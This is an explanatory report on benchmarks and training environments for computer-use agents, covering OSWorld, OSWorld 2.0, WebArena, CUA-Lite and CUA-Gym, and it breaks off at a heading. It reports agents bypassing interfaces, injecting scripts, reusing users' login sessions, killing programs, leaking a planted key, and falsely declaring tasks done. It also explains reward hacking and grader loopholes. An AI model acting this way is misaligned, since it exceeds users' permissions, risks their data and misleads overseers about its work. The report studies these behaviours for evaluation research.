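# Environments for training and testing computer-use and deep-research agents

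## What an agent environment is and what a trajectory records

An agent environment is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task step by step while software records each step and grades the result. The system may be a desktop, a group of websites, or a search engine over a set of documents. Computer-use agents are models that operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes a command line. Deep-research agents search and read many documents to answer a question or write a report. Developers run both kinds of agent in environments to measure what the agents can do and to collect graded attempts for training.

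### One desktop task

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the Chrome browser. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grades tasks like this on a real Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program on another one). In the *reset* before each attempt, software restores a snapshot, a stored copy of the machine's complete state, and opens the files and programs the task needs. The model then receives the request and a screenshot, which is its *observation*. It replies with an *action*, such as a click at pixel (300, 540) or a key combination. The virtual machine executes the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). A script called the *grader* then copies the cookie data out of the virtual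 machine and checks whether Amazon's entries are gone.

The grader reads data that the model never saw. Most of what matters in a computer is *hidden state*. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes application memory, files, databases and network state in this category. For example, a settings page can show that cookies are gone when they are still in the database, so the grader has to check the database. The agent passes this check no matter how it deleted the cookies.

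A language model only takes input and produces output, so a program called the *harness* has to turn each observation and the preceding steps into the model's input, convert the reply into an executable action, and keep the loop going. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a platform that connects many models to many environments, describes the harness as the scaffolding that makes a model an agent. Because the harness determines what the model sees, a score always reflects both the model and the harness.

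### The formal version

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. It is a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of hidden states, that is, every condition the machine could be in, down to the contents of the cookie database.
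- $A$ is the set of permitted actions: clicks, typing, scrolling, and declarations such as "done".
- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$, taken in state $s_t$, leads to state $s_{t+1}$.
- $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward, a number that comes from the grader.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of receiving observation $o_t$ given the state and the action.
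- $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means the agent receives the observation $o_t$ but never the state $s_t$.

A single screenshot is often ambiguous. The same settings page may appear before and after the deletion, and an agent with no record of its own clicks could not tell the two apart. The agent therefore conditions on the history

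$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t)$$

and its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives a probability for each possible next action. A *trajectory* is this history carried through to the end of an attempt, together with the final result. The model's output is text, so its written reasoning counts as part of its actions, and as Li and colleagues note, that reasoning makes up much of the record. A *rollout* is one run of an agent, which produces one trajectory.

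A recorded trajectory can contain more than the model had in its input at a given step. Screenshots fill up a model's input quickly, so harnesses drop old ones. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps three screenshots by default, plus a short text for each earlier action. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model that did about as well with only the latest screenshot as with four.

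The agent's objective is the expected sum of discounted rewards, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. In desktop and web tasks, the reward is typically 1 at the end of a successful run and 0 everywhere else. If $\gamma$ is set to 1, $J(\pi)$ is then the probability that a run passes the grader. A benchmark's success rate estimates this probability and reinforcement learning tries to raise it, so the same kind of environment can be used for both testing and training.

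Papers disagree over how much randomness to include in $P$. Xie and colleagues model each action as leading to a single next state, while Hu and colleagues treat the outcome as often random because network delays and page load times vary. Evidence from Wang and colleagues favours keeping the randomness. They ran one of their models on OSWorld 16 times with its sampling switched off, from nearly identical starting states differing in details such as the system date. A single attempt solved 20.1% of the tasks, but for 38.6% of them, at least one of the 16 attempts succeeded. A reset evidently restores a state close but not identical to the original, and a single run is weak evidence about any one task.

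### From MiniWoB++ to WebArena

Early web environments lacked some of these parts. MiniWoB++, from 2018, let an agent interact with live pages, but *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) counted only 100 toy pages, with an average of 28 elements per page and 3.6 actions per task. For the *Mind2Web* dataset, annotators recorded 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, whose pages averaged 1,135 elements, and saved snapshots of each page. A saved page cannot respond to a click that the annotator never made, so the scoring compared each proposed action with the recorded one. On new tasks from familiar sites, the best model by that measure got 52.0% of steps right and 5.2% of whole tasks. Part of that gap comes from errors adding up over a task, and part may come from valid alternative routes that the comparison marked as wrong. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) then combined live interaction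 with realistic sites and graded the outcome, whatever the sequence of clicks.

WebArena consists of four working websites that researchers host themselves: a shop, a discussion forum, a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab, and a management system for an online store. It also includes a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and reference works such as Wikipedia. The sites run on open-source software with data sampled from their real counterparts, and scripts reset them to a fixed initial state. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. For questions, the grader checks for an exact match or a required phrase, or uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same when wording varies. For tasks that change something, a program fetches the relevant content and inspects it. If the task is to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program finds the latest post and checks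 that it is in the right forum and contains the right words.

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. When one more sentence in its instructions told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 scored only 11.70% because it gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks. By October 2026, the best scores among the 15 models tested in *CUA-Lite* (Zhou et al.) were 53.3% on WebArena and 91.2% on MiniWoB++, with the leading models at medium reasoning effort.

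The highest achievable score on WebArena is unclear. Half of the failures by students who attempted its tasks came from misreading the request or leaving the answer or the work incomplete, which shows carelessness more than impossible tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025), which uses a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks, therefore overinterprets the students' success rate by citing it as a sign that many of the original tasks cannot be done.

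### Where trajectories come from

People can supply trajectories by doing tasks themselves. AgentNet, a dataset that Wang and colleagues collected, holds 22,625 human tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, with an average of 18.6 steps. A tool running in the background on the annotators' own computers captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and a structured description of the elements on screen. One task can yield thousands of low-level signals, so rules merge key presses into typed text and discard the path of the mouse between clicks. The software also pairs each action with a screenshot from just before it happened. For a click, it uses a frame from before the mouse started moving, because a pointer already on the button would reveal where to click.

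Recordings that contained mistakes were still usable, because a language model inspected every step and flagged wrong or redundant ones. Training skipped those steps, but the reasoning attached to later steps could refer back to the error and correct it. This reasoning was synthetic, since a recording captures what a person did but not why. A model trained by plain imitation on about 27,000 recordings solved 4.4% of OSWorld tasks, while one trained on a set of the same size with the added reasoning solved 18.5%.

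A second source of trajectories is a stronger model, which writes out its reasoning as it works. The developer runs this model on many tasks and keeps the trajectories that pass the grader. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou and colleagues gathered about 82,000 training samples this way from GPT-5.5 and two Qwen models. Wang and colleagues added 8,000 machine-generated trajectories to their human ones for their largest model.

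With both suppliers, the learner sees only situations that a competent operator gets into. After it makes a mistake, it may face a screen unlike any in the data, where it is more likely to make another. Hu and colleagues note that with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the worst-case loss over $H$ steps can grow with $H^2\varepsilon$ rather than $H\varepsilon$. The remedy is to train the agent on its own rollouts, including the failures.

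### Two ways to learn from them

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate each step of successful trajectories. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, the log-probability of the recorded actions given what came before them. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on GPT-5.5's successful runs. Its score rose from 22.6% to 44.8% on desktop tasks and from 4.4% to 60.0% on web tasks. When they removed the teacher's reasoning from the data, the desktop score fell to 37.2%. These are large gains from a few thousand samples, but the desktop tests used the same applications as the training, so they don't show how well the model would perform on unfamiliar software.

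*Reinforcement learning* uses the agent's own rollouts and makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It needs a baseline, because a reward of 1 means little on a task that the agent always solves and a great deal on one that it nearly always fails. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper substitute called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and each run's reward $r_i$ is measured against the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

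$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

This number is the run's *advantage*. The update makes everything the model wrote in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with limits on how much one update can change the model.

If 2 of 8 runs succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. If all 8 runs fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those runs (implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero).

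Task difficulty therefore matters as much as the number of tasks. If an agent solves a task 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of 8 attempts contain a success. At a 5% success rate, 34% do, and at any rate between 30% and 70%, at least 94% of groups contain both successes and failures. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* recommends roughly that range, with a sampler that adjusts as the agent improves. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou and colleagues probably trained on some tasks that the agent already solved too often. GRPO on one set of desktop tasks brought no improvement on held-out ones, and they suspect that the model had already learned what those tasks could teach from fine-tuning on the teacher's runs from the same source. GRPO on a different set raised the score on held-out office tasks from 32.8% to 38.6%.

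Partial credit can provide a training signal on hard tasks, because eight failed runs can still receive different scores if the grader gives points for each condition met. It also reduces another problem with the method, which is that a run with 40 good steps and one fatal click gets a negative advantage on all 41. But because the method divides by $\sigma$, when one run out of 8 earns some credit and the others earn none, that run's advantage is about +2.65 whether the credit was 1.0 or 0.1. Meeting a trivial condition, or one that the grader checks badly, then affects the model's training as strongly as a real success would.

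### Testing and training pull apart

For test results to be comparable, agents should face the same starting state, step limit and grader, and other people should be able to repeat the run. Yet most previously published scores for computer-use agents come with no script for rerunning them, according to Zhou and colleagues in *CUA-Lite*. Test answers must also stay out of the training data, so Wang and colleagues made sure that AgentNet shared no tasks with OSWorld.

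Above all, training needs many tasks. OSWorld has 369 test tasks, each with a hand-written check, whereas CUA-Lite offers over 30,000 desktop tasks for training, which is hard to achieve without generating tasks and graders automatically. Training also needs speed, since producing rollouts often takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. CUA-Lite therefore rebuilds OSWorld's desktop as a lightweight container that uses 0.6 GB of memory instead of 3.8 GB. Across 13 models, scores on the copy differed from those on the original by 2.7 points on average and 5.0 at most, and the ranking barely changed. Differences of this size are acceptable for training but a concern for testing, because the four leading models in the same paper's OSWorld results score between 71.1% and 78.7%, each about two to four points from the next.

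Grader errors also do different damage in testing and training. A wrong pass in a test inflates the score by a fraction of a point, but in training it teaches the model to produce more of whatever earned the pass. The model may end up satisfying the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training therefore needs reliable graders more than testing does, but its graders are often less reliable because nobody can check tens of thousands of them by hand. Zhou and colleagues report in *CUA-Lite* that they did not fully audit their graders and that some training rewards may have gone to runs that failed.

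Developers sometimes train on tasks from a good test when other suitable tasks are scarce. The official training tasks in CUA-Lite's mobile environment were much easier than the test tasks, so the team trained on 37 of the test tasks and held out 52 related ones to measure progress. The model's average partial credit on those 52 rose from 34.6% to 46.7%. Each of the 52 belongs to the same family as a training task, so the gain is evidence of improvement only on familiar kinds of tasks.

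## OSWorld: testing agents on a real desktop

OSWorld has 369 tasks, such as deleting Amazon's browser cookies, each with its own set-up script and grader. When Xie and colleagues released the test in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. The models mostly struggled to find the right place to click and lacked knowledge of how the software worked. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5%, but the test had changed in the meantime.

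### Repairing the original test

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that maintains OSWorld, spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release. Within 15 months it had still received about 300 reports of faults, and roughly ten people spent two months on repairs. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presents the repaired benchmark and lists the faults.

Many faults came from live websites. Some sites blocked the agent as a bot, and one task required an export function that speedtest.net had since removed. Some set-up scripts pressed keys in LibreOffice, a free office suite, before it had finished loading. Graders also rejected correct work. One task asked the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The agent could reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone, but the grader did not accept both. Annotators had also marked changing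 the VS Code editor's background as impossible, although an extension could do it.

XLANG Lab reports that it mostly rewrote graders and changed instructions only where it had to, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says in its review of OSWorld that the July 2025 update affected most task instructions and that about 10% of them changed again later. Either way, the scores from 2024 and 2026 come from different tests. Most of the progress is still real, because scores kept rising after the repair. In July 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.9% of the repaired tasks, and CoACT-1, the best system that combined a model with extra software, completed 60.76%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was at 86.0% and the best combined system at 90.2%, according to the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results published by the agent company Yutori.

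The claim that agents now outperform people is less secure. The human score comes from the original study, whose graders would have failed some correct human work too, so people would probably score higher on the repaired tasks. The tasks are also easy. Epoch AI interprets a near-perfect score to mean that a model can do simple jobs in popular open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document.

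### Building OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 the same group released *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which has 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original. The times are rough because two annotators gave a range for each task, such as 10–30 minutes, and the researchers combined the midpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, about ten times as many as agents need in the original.

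The researchers host 31 websites for these tasks. Most are mock applications, self-contained imitations of real services. MailHub stands in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack, and VaultBank for an online bank. The altered names keep an agent from going to the real Gmail after it closes a tab. A task author writes a site's starting contents into a structured file, and after the run the grader reads the final contents and any files the agent uploaded. A redesign of the real Gmail can't break such a task. Agents can still use the open web, however, so some variation between runs remains.

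Everything on the machine belongs to one user, and names, dates, amounts and earlier messages agree across the mailbox, the bank account and the files on the desktop. This matters because many tasks require the agent to compare sources, and an accidental contradiction would look just like a deliberate one.

Ten tasks change while the agent is working, when a new email or chat message alters the requirements. In six tasks, something is missing or wrong, and the agent should ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and may reveal only facts that the task author supplied. Earlier tests mostly lacked these realistic features, but few tasks include them. In the group of six, a single success moves the completion rate by 17 percentage points.

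The grader checks the final state, as in the original, but splits this check into an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Programs check most of them, and a model judge answers yes-or-no questions for the rest, such as whether an email suits its purpose. These answers account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task. The judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of the judged checkpoints from 20 tasks. If all checkpoints carry equal weight, an average task has about three that depend on the judge, and a judge with this accuracy would get at least one of them wrong on about 4% of tasks.

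Quality control had three stages. First, a coding agent wrote tests that ran the grader on expected solutions. Then two people completed each task and checked that the instructions were sufficient and that the checkpoints measured real progress. Finally, several leading agents attempted the task, which revealed solutions that its author had not foreseen. Throughout, reviewers looked for graders that gave undeserved credit or took points off correct work over harmless formatting. For instance, a grader that compared only the waypoints of a walking route would also accept a driving route.

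Some problems remained. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later labelled the recorded runs of four agents, and people verified the labels. Depending on the agent, 31% to 43% of runs plausibly involved a mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or grader registered. These figures are not error rates for the grader, because the label also covers expired sessions and missing files, and a run with this label can also have other causes of failure. They suggest, however, that the test caused some failures attributed to the agent.

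### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended a conference, given a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs back. The agent has to submit a claim through ExpenseFlow, an imitation of a corporate expense system. The travel policy is already open, and the supporting evidence is spread over a mailbox, a bank account, the desktop and an earlier claim. Yuan and colleagues document a run that took 493 steps across five applications:

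- Steps 1 to 9: the agent read the policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense (10120 for conference airfare) and lists the documents to attach.
- Steps 10 to 102: it went through the mailbox for tickets and receipts. One Airbnb receipt shows a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so there were several wrong amounts to copy.
- Step 139: it opened the earlier claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
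- Step 249: it filtered the bank records for travel and found two flights and two stays to match against the receipts.
- Step 274: it wrote and ran a short Python program that put screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents.
- Steps 290 to 492: it filled in the form, entered five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim.

The task can also deliver a new email that changes the claim, and it contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

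This run earned 0.76 of the available credit. The agent got a location wrong in the daily allowances and left a few images out of the attachments. To fill in the form, it needed information from the policy, receipts, bank records and earlier claim, some of which it had seen hundreds of steps earlier.

### Binary completion and partial score

OSWorld 2.0 reports a partial score and binary completion. The partial score is the average credit over all checkpoints, and the expense claim contributes 0.76 to it. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, so the same claim counts as a failure.

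The two can be far apart even for a very accurate agent. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and the agent passes each one 97% of the time, independently of the others. Its expected partial score is 97%, but its chance of completing the task is only

$$0.97^{27} \approx 0.44$$

With 99% accuracy per checkpoint, the chance rises to 76%, and with 90% it falls to 6%.

Real checkpoints are not independent. An agent that misreads the policy may enter several account codes wrongly at once, and some tasks are easier than others from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.8's best result was a partial score of 54.8% with 20.6% of tasks complete. If each of 27 checkpoints were an independent event with a 54.8% chance, it would complete fewer than one task in a million. The successes are therefore heavily concentrated in particular tasks. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, so the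 average on the others is

$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 43\%$$

Opus 4.8 was therefore usually a long way from finishing the tasks it failed, and not just one careless error short.

Partial credit is more useful for comparing weak agents, which complete almost no tasks. But it is a poor measure of how much work a person would save. Someone who receives the faulty expense claim has to find the wrong allowance before correcting it, which might mean checking all five lines.

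### The first results

Yuan and colleagues tested seven models with a limit of 500 steps per task. In the single-action setting, the model sends one action and waits for the next screenshot, while in the batched setting it can send several actions at once. The table gives most of the results, with each model at its highest reasoning level.

| Model | Actions | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
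|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | single | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | single | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2.4 |

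At these prices, one pass through all 108 tasks with Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800. Including the cost of failed attempts, each completed task costs about $350 with Opus 4.8 and $196 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also wrote a sixth as much text as Opus 4.8 (37,000 tokens per task, compared with 224,000).

Small differences in the table mean little. The two Opus models in the batched setting are 2.4 points apart, which is two or three tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval around 20.6% would run from roughly 13% to 29%. Opus 4.7's binary completion was over four points higher with batching, while its partial score stayed the same. The harness may have caused that gain, or it could be chance.

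A higher step limit helped Opus 4.7 but not GPT-5.5, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from a data company that supported the project, which includes results for lower step limits. With single actions, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks within 150 steps, 13.0% within 300 and 13.9% within 500. Its partial score rose from 20.3% to 39.8% and then to 49.1%. The last 200 steps added nine points of partial credit but only about one more completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% under all three limits because it usually stopped long before reaching them.

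Completion rates also fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and about 5% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes. None of the four models in this comparison, which left out Opus 4.8, completed any of the 17 longest tasks. With so few tasks, though, a model with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all of them about one time in six. Even among tasks that take people under half an hour, the agents' average partial score was high on only 11% and low on 44%.

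### Newer scores

Scores rose quickly over the following months but became harder to compare. By September, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), so the newer figures come from Snorkel AI and the models' developers. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, collects the developers' figures and notes how each run differed. It also mentions a revised release of the benchmark from August that changed tasks and grading. Yuan and colleagues advise against comparing scores from different releases.

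| Model | Figure from | Binary completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% | maximum effort, batched |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | maximum effort, batched |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.3% | 69.6% | maximum effort, batched |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, via Steel.dev | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta's own harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | maximum effort, batched |
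| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, via Steel.dev | 41.7% | 77.9% | modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, via Steel.dev | not given | 72.6% | offline subset of tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, via Steel.dev | not given | 69.2% | offline subset, best of three runs |

Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings and doesn't explain why the two binary completion rates differ by 13 points. The higher rate, 44.33%, may not cover every task, because it matches 43 completed tasks out of 97 but no whole number out of the full 108. Anthropic reports an average partial score of 70.6% over five runs, which is much closer to the partial score of the lower entry. The safest conclusion is that Opus 5 completes between 30% and 45% of the tasks, well above the 20.6% of Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI's table doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

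Partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 are easy to mistake for success rates. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The 72.6% is an average over checkpoints, so it isn't directly comparable to the human success rate on the original OSWorld, which is almost the same number. Opus 5, whose partial scores fall both above and below 72.6%, left more than half of the tasks unfinished. Epoch AI charts binary completion, whereas Steel.dev ranks models by partial score because it separates them more clearly.

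### How the runs fail

The agents in Yuan and colleagues' first tests could click, type and write code competently, but they mostly failed to keep track of what the task required. They forgot a file format or naming rule from the instructions, or an amount they had read early on and needed later. Agents often keep such facts only in their running notes or reasoning, which harnesses may shorten as a run gets longer.

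Messages that arrive during a task cause similar trouble. In one task, an accountant needs a purchase-order form that follows a manager's rules. While the agent is reading a colleague's request, the manager makes an exception for a camera. Later she raises the spending limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

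Other agents guessed when they should have asked. In one student visa application, the bank certificate showed $12,000, but the programme cost $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and then submitted the application. It still lost some credit, which the researchers attributed to a fault in the grader.

A few tasks are hard for agents that work from screenshots, because the screen can change before the agent acts. On a hotel booking site, for example, a pop-up keeps moving, and by the time the agent clicks the close button, the button is somewhere else. More reasoning makes this worse, since the agent takes longer to act.

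Agents also declared tasks finished with important work undone or unchecked, in 75% to 83% of runs depending on the model. One agent took 202 steps to build a bracket from an engineering drawing, using the design program FreeCAD. The result looked right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the run scored 0.35.

Every model spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing them. Routine verification took another 9.8%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that more self-monitoring and repair should bring large gains. That is plausible, but the low share could also mean that agents fail to notice their errors. More attempts at recovery alone would not be enough, because in 98 of its 108 runs, Opus 4.7 at some point repeated recoveries or checks without getting closer to a solution.

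### Shortcuts and side effects

GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code and files in 77 of its 108 runs, and mainly through the screen, as a person would, in only 5. One task tests reactions to a moving image by requiring a passing score in Chrome's dinosaur game. GPT-5.5 injected a script into the page to read the pixels and press the keys. When it had trouble with the moving pop-up on the hotel site, it searched the site's code, found hidden addresses for opening the booking page, called them with the user's login session, and received full marks.

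This follows from grading only the final state. Binary completion measures whether the work got done, and an agent can complete a task without facing the difficulty its author built in. Yuan and colleagues therefore labelled runs by whether the agent had encountered that difficulty, and they marked the dinosaur game as untested.

Yuan and colleagues also counted how often agents bypassed the visible interface. GPT-5.5 did so in 27 of 108 runs and Opus 4.7 in 45. GPT-5.5 read hidden application data in 16 runs and Opus 4.7 in 14, mostly from the browser. They call all of this unsafe, but the category is broad. Most of Opus 4.7's cases were changes to the system environment, which may be harmless on a test machine. Other cases would be more worrying to users, such as the 12 of 216 runs in which an agent reused login credentials for its own actions. Another agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice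 and dismissed its document recovery warnings, which could destroy unsaved work on a real computer.

For some tasks, a separate safety report records side effects that don't affect the score. Eight checks cover leaked credentials, damaged documents, a full disk, processes left running, and changes to system permissions and protections. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to complete a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab. At step 56 it saw a fake secret access key that the researchers had planted in one of the files. At step 391 it confirmed that the same file was in the uploaded project, and the run earned full marks. In an audio task, an agent noticed that only 398 MB of disk space remained, downloaded 372 MB of files anyway and filled the disk. These individual cases show that a run can earn a perfect score despite causing serious harm, but not how often this happens.

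### How well 108 tasks represent computer work

About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of annotators whom Yuan and colleagues trained. The annotators learned about each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and the software itself, and took ideas from Reddit and their own work. Interviews with practitioners led to good tasks but took too much effort to repeat at scale, and questionnaires produced few usable ones. Most tasks therefore reflect what well-prepared outsiders believe professionals do at a computer.

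The tasks reflect the surroundings of the people who made them. Research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the tasks, and examples include conference expenses, a student visa and a course timetable. The browser appears in 62 of the 108 tasks, while most specialised programs appear in three or fewer. FreeCAD appears in two, far too few to tell whether an agent can do an engineer's work.

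Yuan and colleagues also matched the tasks to occupations and weighted the occupations by total wages. Document preparation came first with 23.8%, followed by software and databases with 17.8%. They matched tasks by keywords and application names, using rules that GPT-5.5 helped write. This method shows which occupations the tasks resemble, but not how much of those occupations' work they cover.

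Automatic grading restricts the selection further. When a task had too many acceptable results to check reliably, the researchers either made its instructions more specific or dropped the task. Work that depends on taste, negotiation or open-ended judgement is therefore hard to include. The researchers also selected for length and complexity, so the binary completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't measure the share of everyday computer work that agents can do. Someone who mostly requests tasks that take a few minutes may well see success rates closer to those on OSWorld-Verified.

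## CUA-Gym: generating training tasks, applications and graders automatically

OSWorld 2.0 needed trained annotators and several rounds of checking to produce 108 tasks, but reinforcement learning needs thousands. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 32,112 training tasks, with their starting states and graders, and to build 94 mock web applications for the tasks to take place in. The team comes from XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, and Alibaba's Qwen group. Two models trained on part of this material gained 8 and 10 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the original OSWorld, but only 4 and 2 points on WebArena's websites. Researchers disagree about whether agents now need more environments or better ones, and most of the relevant experiments are small.

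### Why a training task is expensive

A computer-use training item has three parts: an instruction, a starting state, and a grader that scores the final state between 0 and 1. A mathematics item needs only a question and its answer, but for a desktop task someone has to write one script that creates the files and opens the programs, and another that inspects the result. Both scripts have to match the instruction. If the task is to chart quarterly sales and the spreadsheet has no sales column, every attempt fails. If the grader checks for the chart only on the first sheet but the instruction doesn't specify a sheet, some correct attempts fail. Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert needs hours to write one item. Each new application also has its own file formats and ways of inspecting them.

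Training data that is easier to produce lacks one of these parts. Recordings of human work, such as AgentNet, have no grader, so a model can only imitate them. Model judges can grade almost any task from screenshots, but they pass some failed runs, which makes them risky for reinforcement learning.

### Separate agents for the solution and the grader

The pipeline starts from a list of an application's functions. The list for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 entries, such as number formats and conditional formatting. A model writes instructions that use these functions and describes the files and data that each starting state must contain. Automatic checks reject instructions that are too similar to earlier ones. Three agents then turn each instruction into a complete item:

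- The *Generator* writes two scripts and runs them on separate virtual machines. One script creates the starting state. The other creates the *golden state*, which shows the task correctly done.
- The *Discriminator* writes the grader. It can read the instruction and inspect the state of both machines, but it can't open the Generator's scripts or working folder.
- The *Orchestrator* runs the grader on both machines and decides whether to accept the item.

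The Orchestrator accepts an item if both scripts run without errors, the starting state scores exactly 0, the golden state scores exactly 1, and the grader contains none of six forbidden shortcuts, such as returning a fixed score or giving credit for a file without checking its contents. If a condition fails, the Discriminator writes a report, the Generator revises its scripts, and another round begins. The Orchestrator drops the item after five failed rounds, because an instruction that fails that many times is usually ambiguous or impossible.

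Wang and colleagues used separate agents to build the golden state and write the grader because an agent that does both tends to write a grader that checks how it built the golden state. Such a grader may reveal little about whether an agent has completed the task.

### One spreadsheet task

One task is to write a spreadsheet formula that uses TEXT to pad employee IDs with leading zeros to five digits. The Generator's first script puts the IDs 42, 7, 1356, 890 and 15 into cells A2 to A6, leaves B2 to B6 empty and opens the file in LibreOffice Calc. Its second script builds the golden state, with `=TEXT(A2,"00000")` in B2 and matching formulas below it, so that B2 shows 00042.

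The Discriminator's grader presses Ctrl+S in case the agent forgot to save. It then reads the formulas from the file and awards points as follows:

- 0.40 if B2 contains a TEXT formula with five zeros and a reference to A2
- 0.30 for TEXT formulas with five zeros in the other four cells, or 0.075 per cell
- 0.30 for references to the ID in the same row, or 0.06 per cell

The starting state earns 0 and the golden state earns 1.

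If a single agent had written both the golden sheet and the grader, it might have typed finished values such as 00042 into the sheet and made the grader check for those values. The two states would still score 0 and 1, but an agent that entered proper formulas would fail because the grader would find a formula instead of 00042. A Discriminator working from the instruction would check for a TEXT formula, so the golden sheet would fail and the Generator would have to correct it.

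The published grader for this task still makes mistakes. It only checks that five zeros appear somewhere in the formula, so `=TEXT(A2,"000000")` gets full marks even though it pads the IDs to six digits. An agent that produces the right IDs but wraps the function in a condition that leaves the cell blank when there is no ID gets only 0.30. Typing the plain text "A2" into B2, "A3" into B3 and so on also gets 0.30, because the last check looks for the name of the cell and doesn't require a formula. The Orchestrator can't catch these mistakes because it tests the grader on only two states, and an agent in training can reach many others.

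### Votes and test runs

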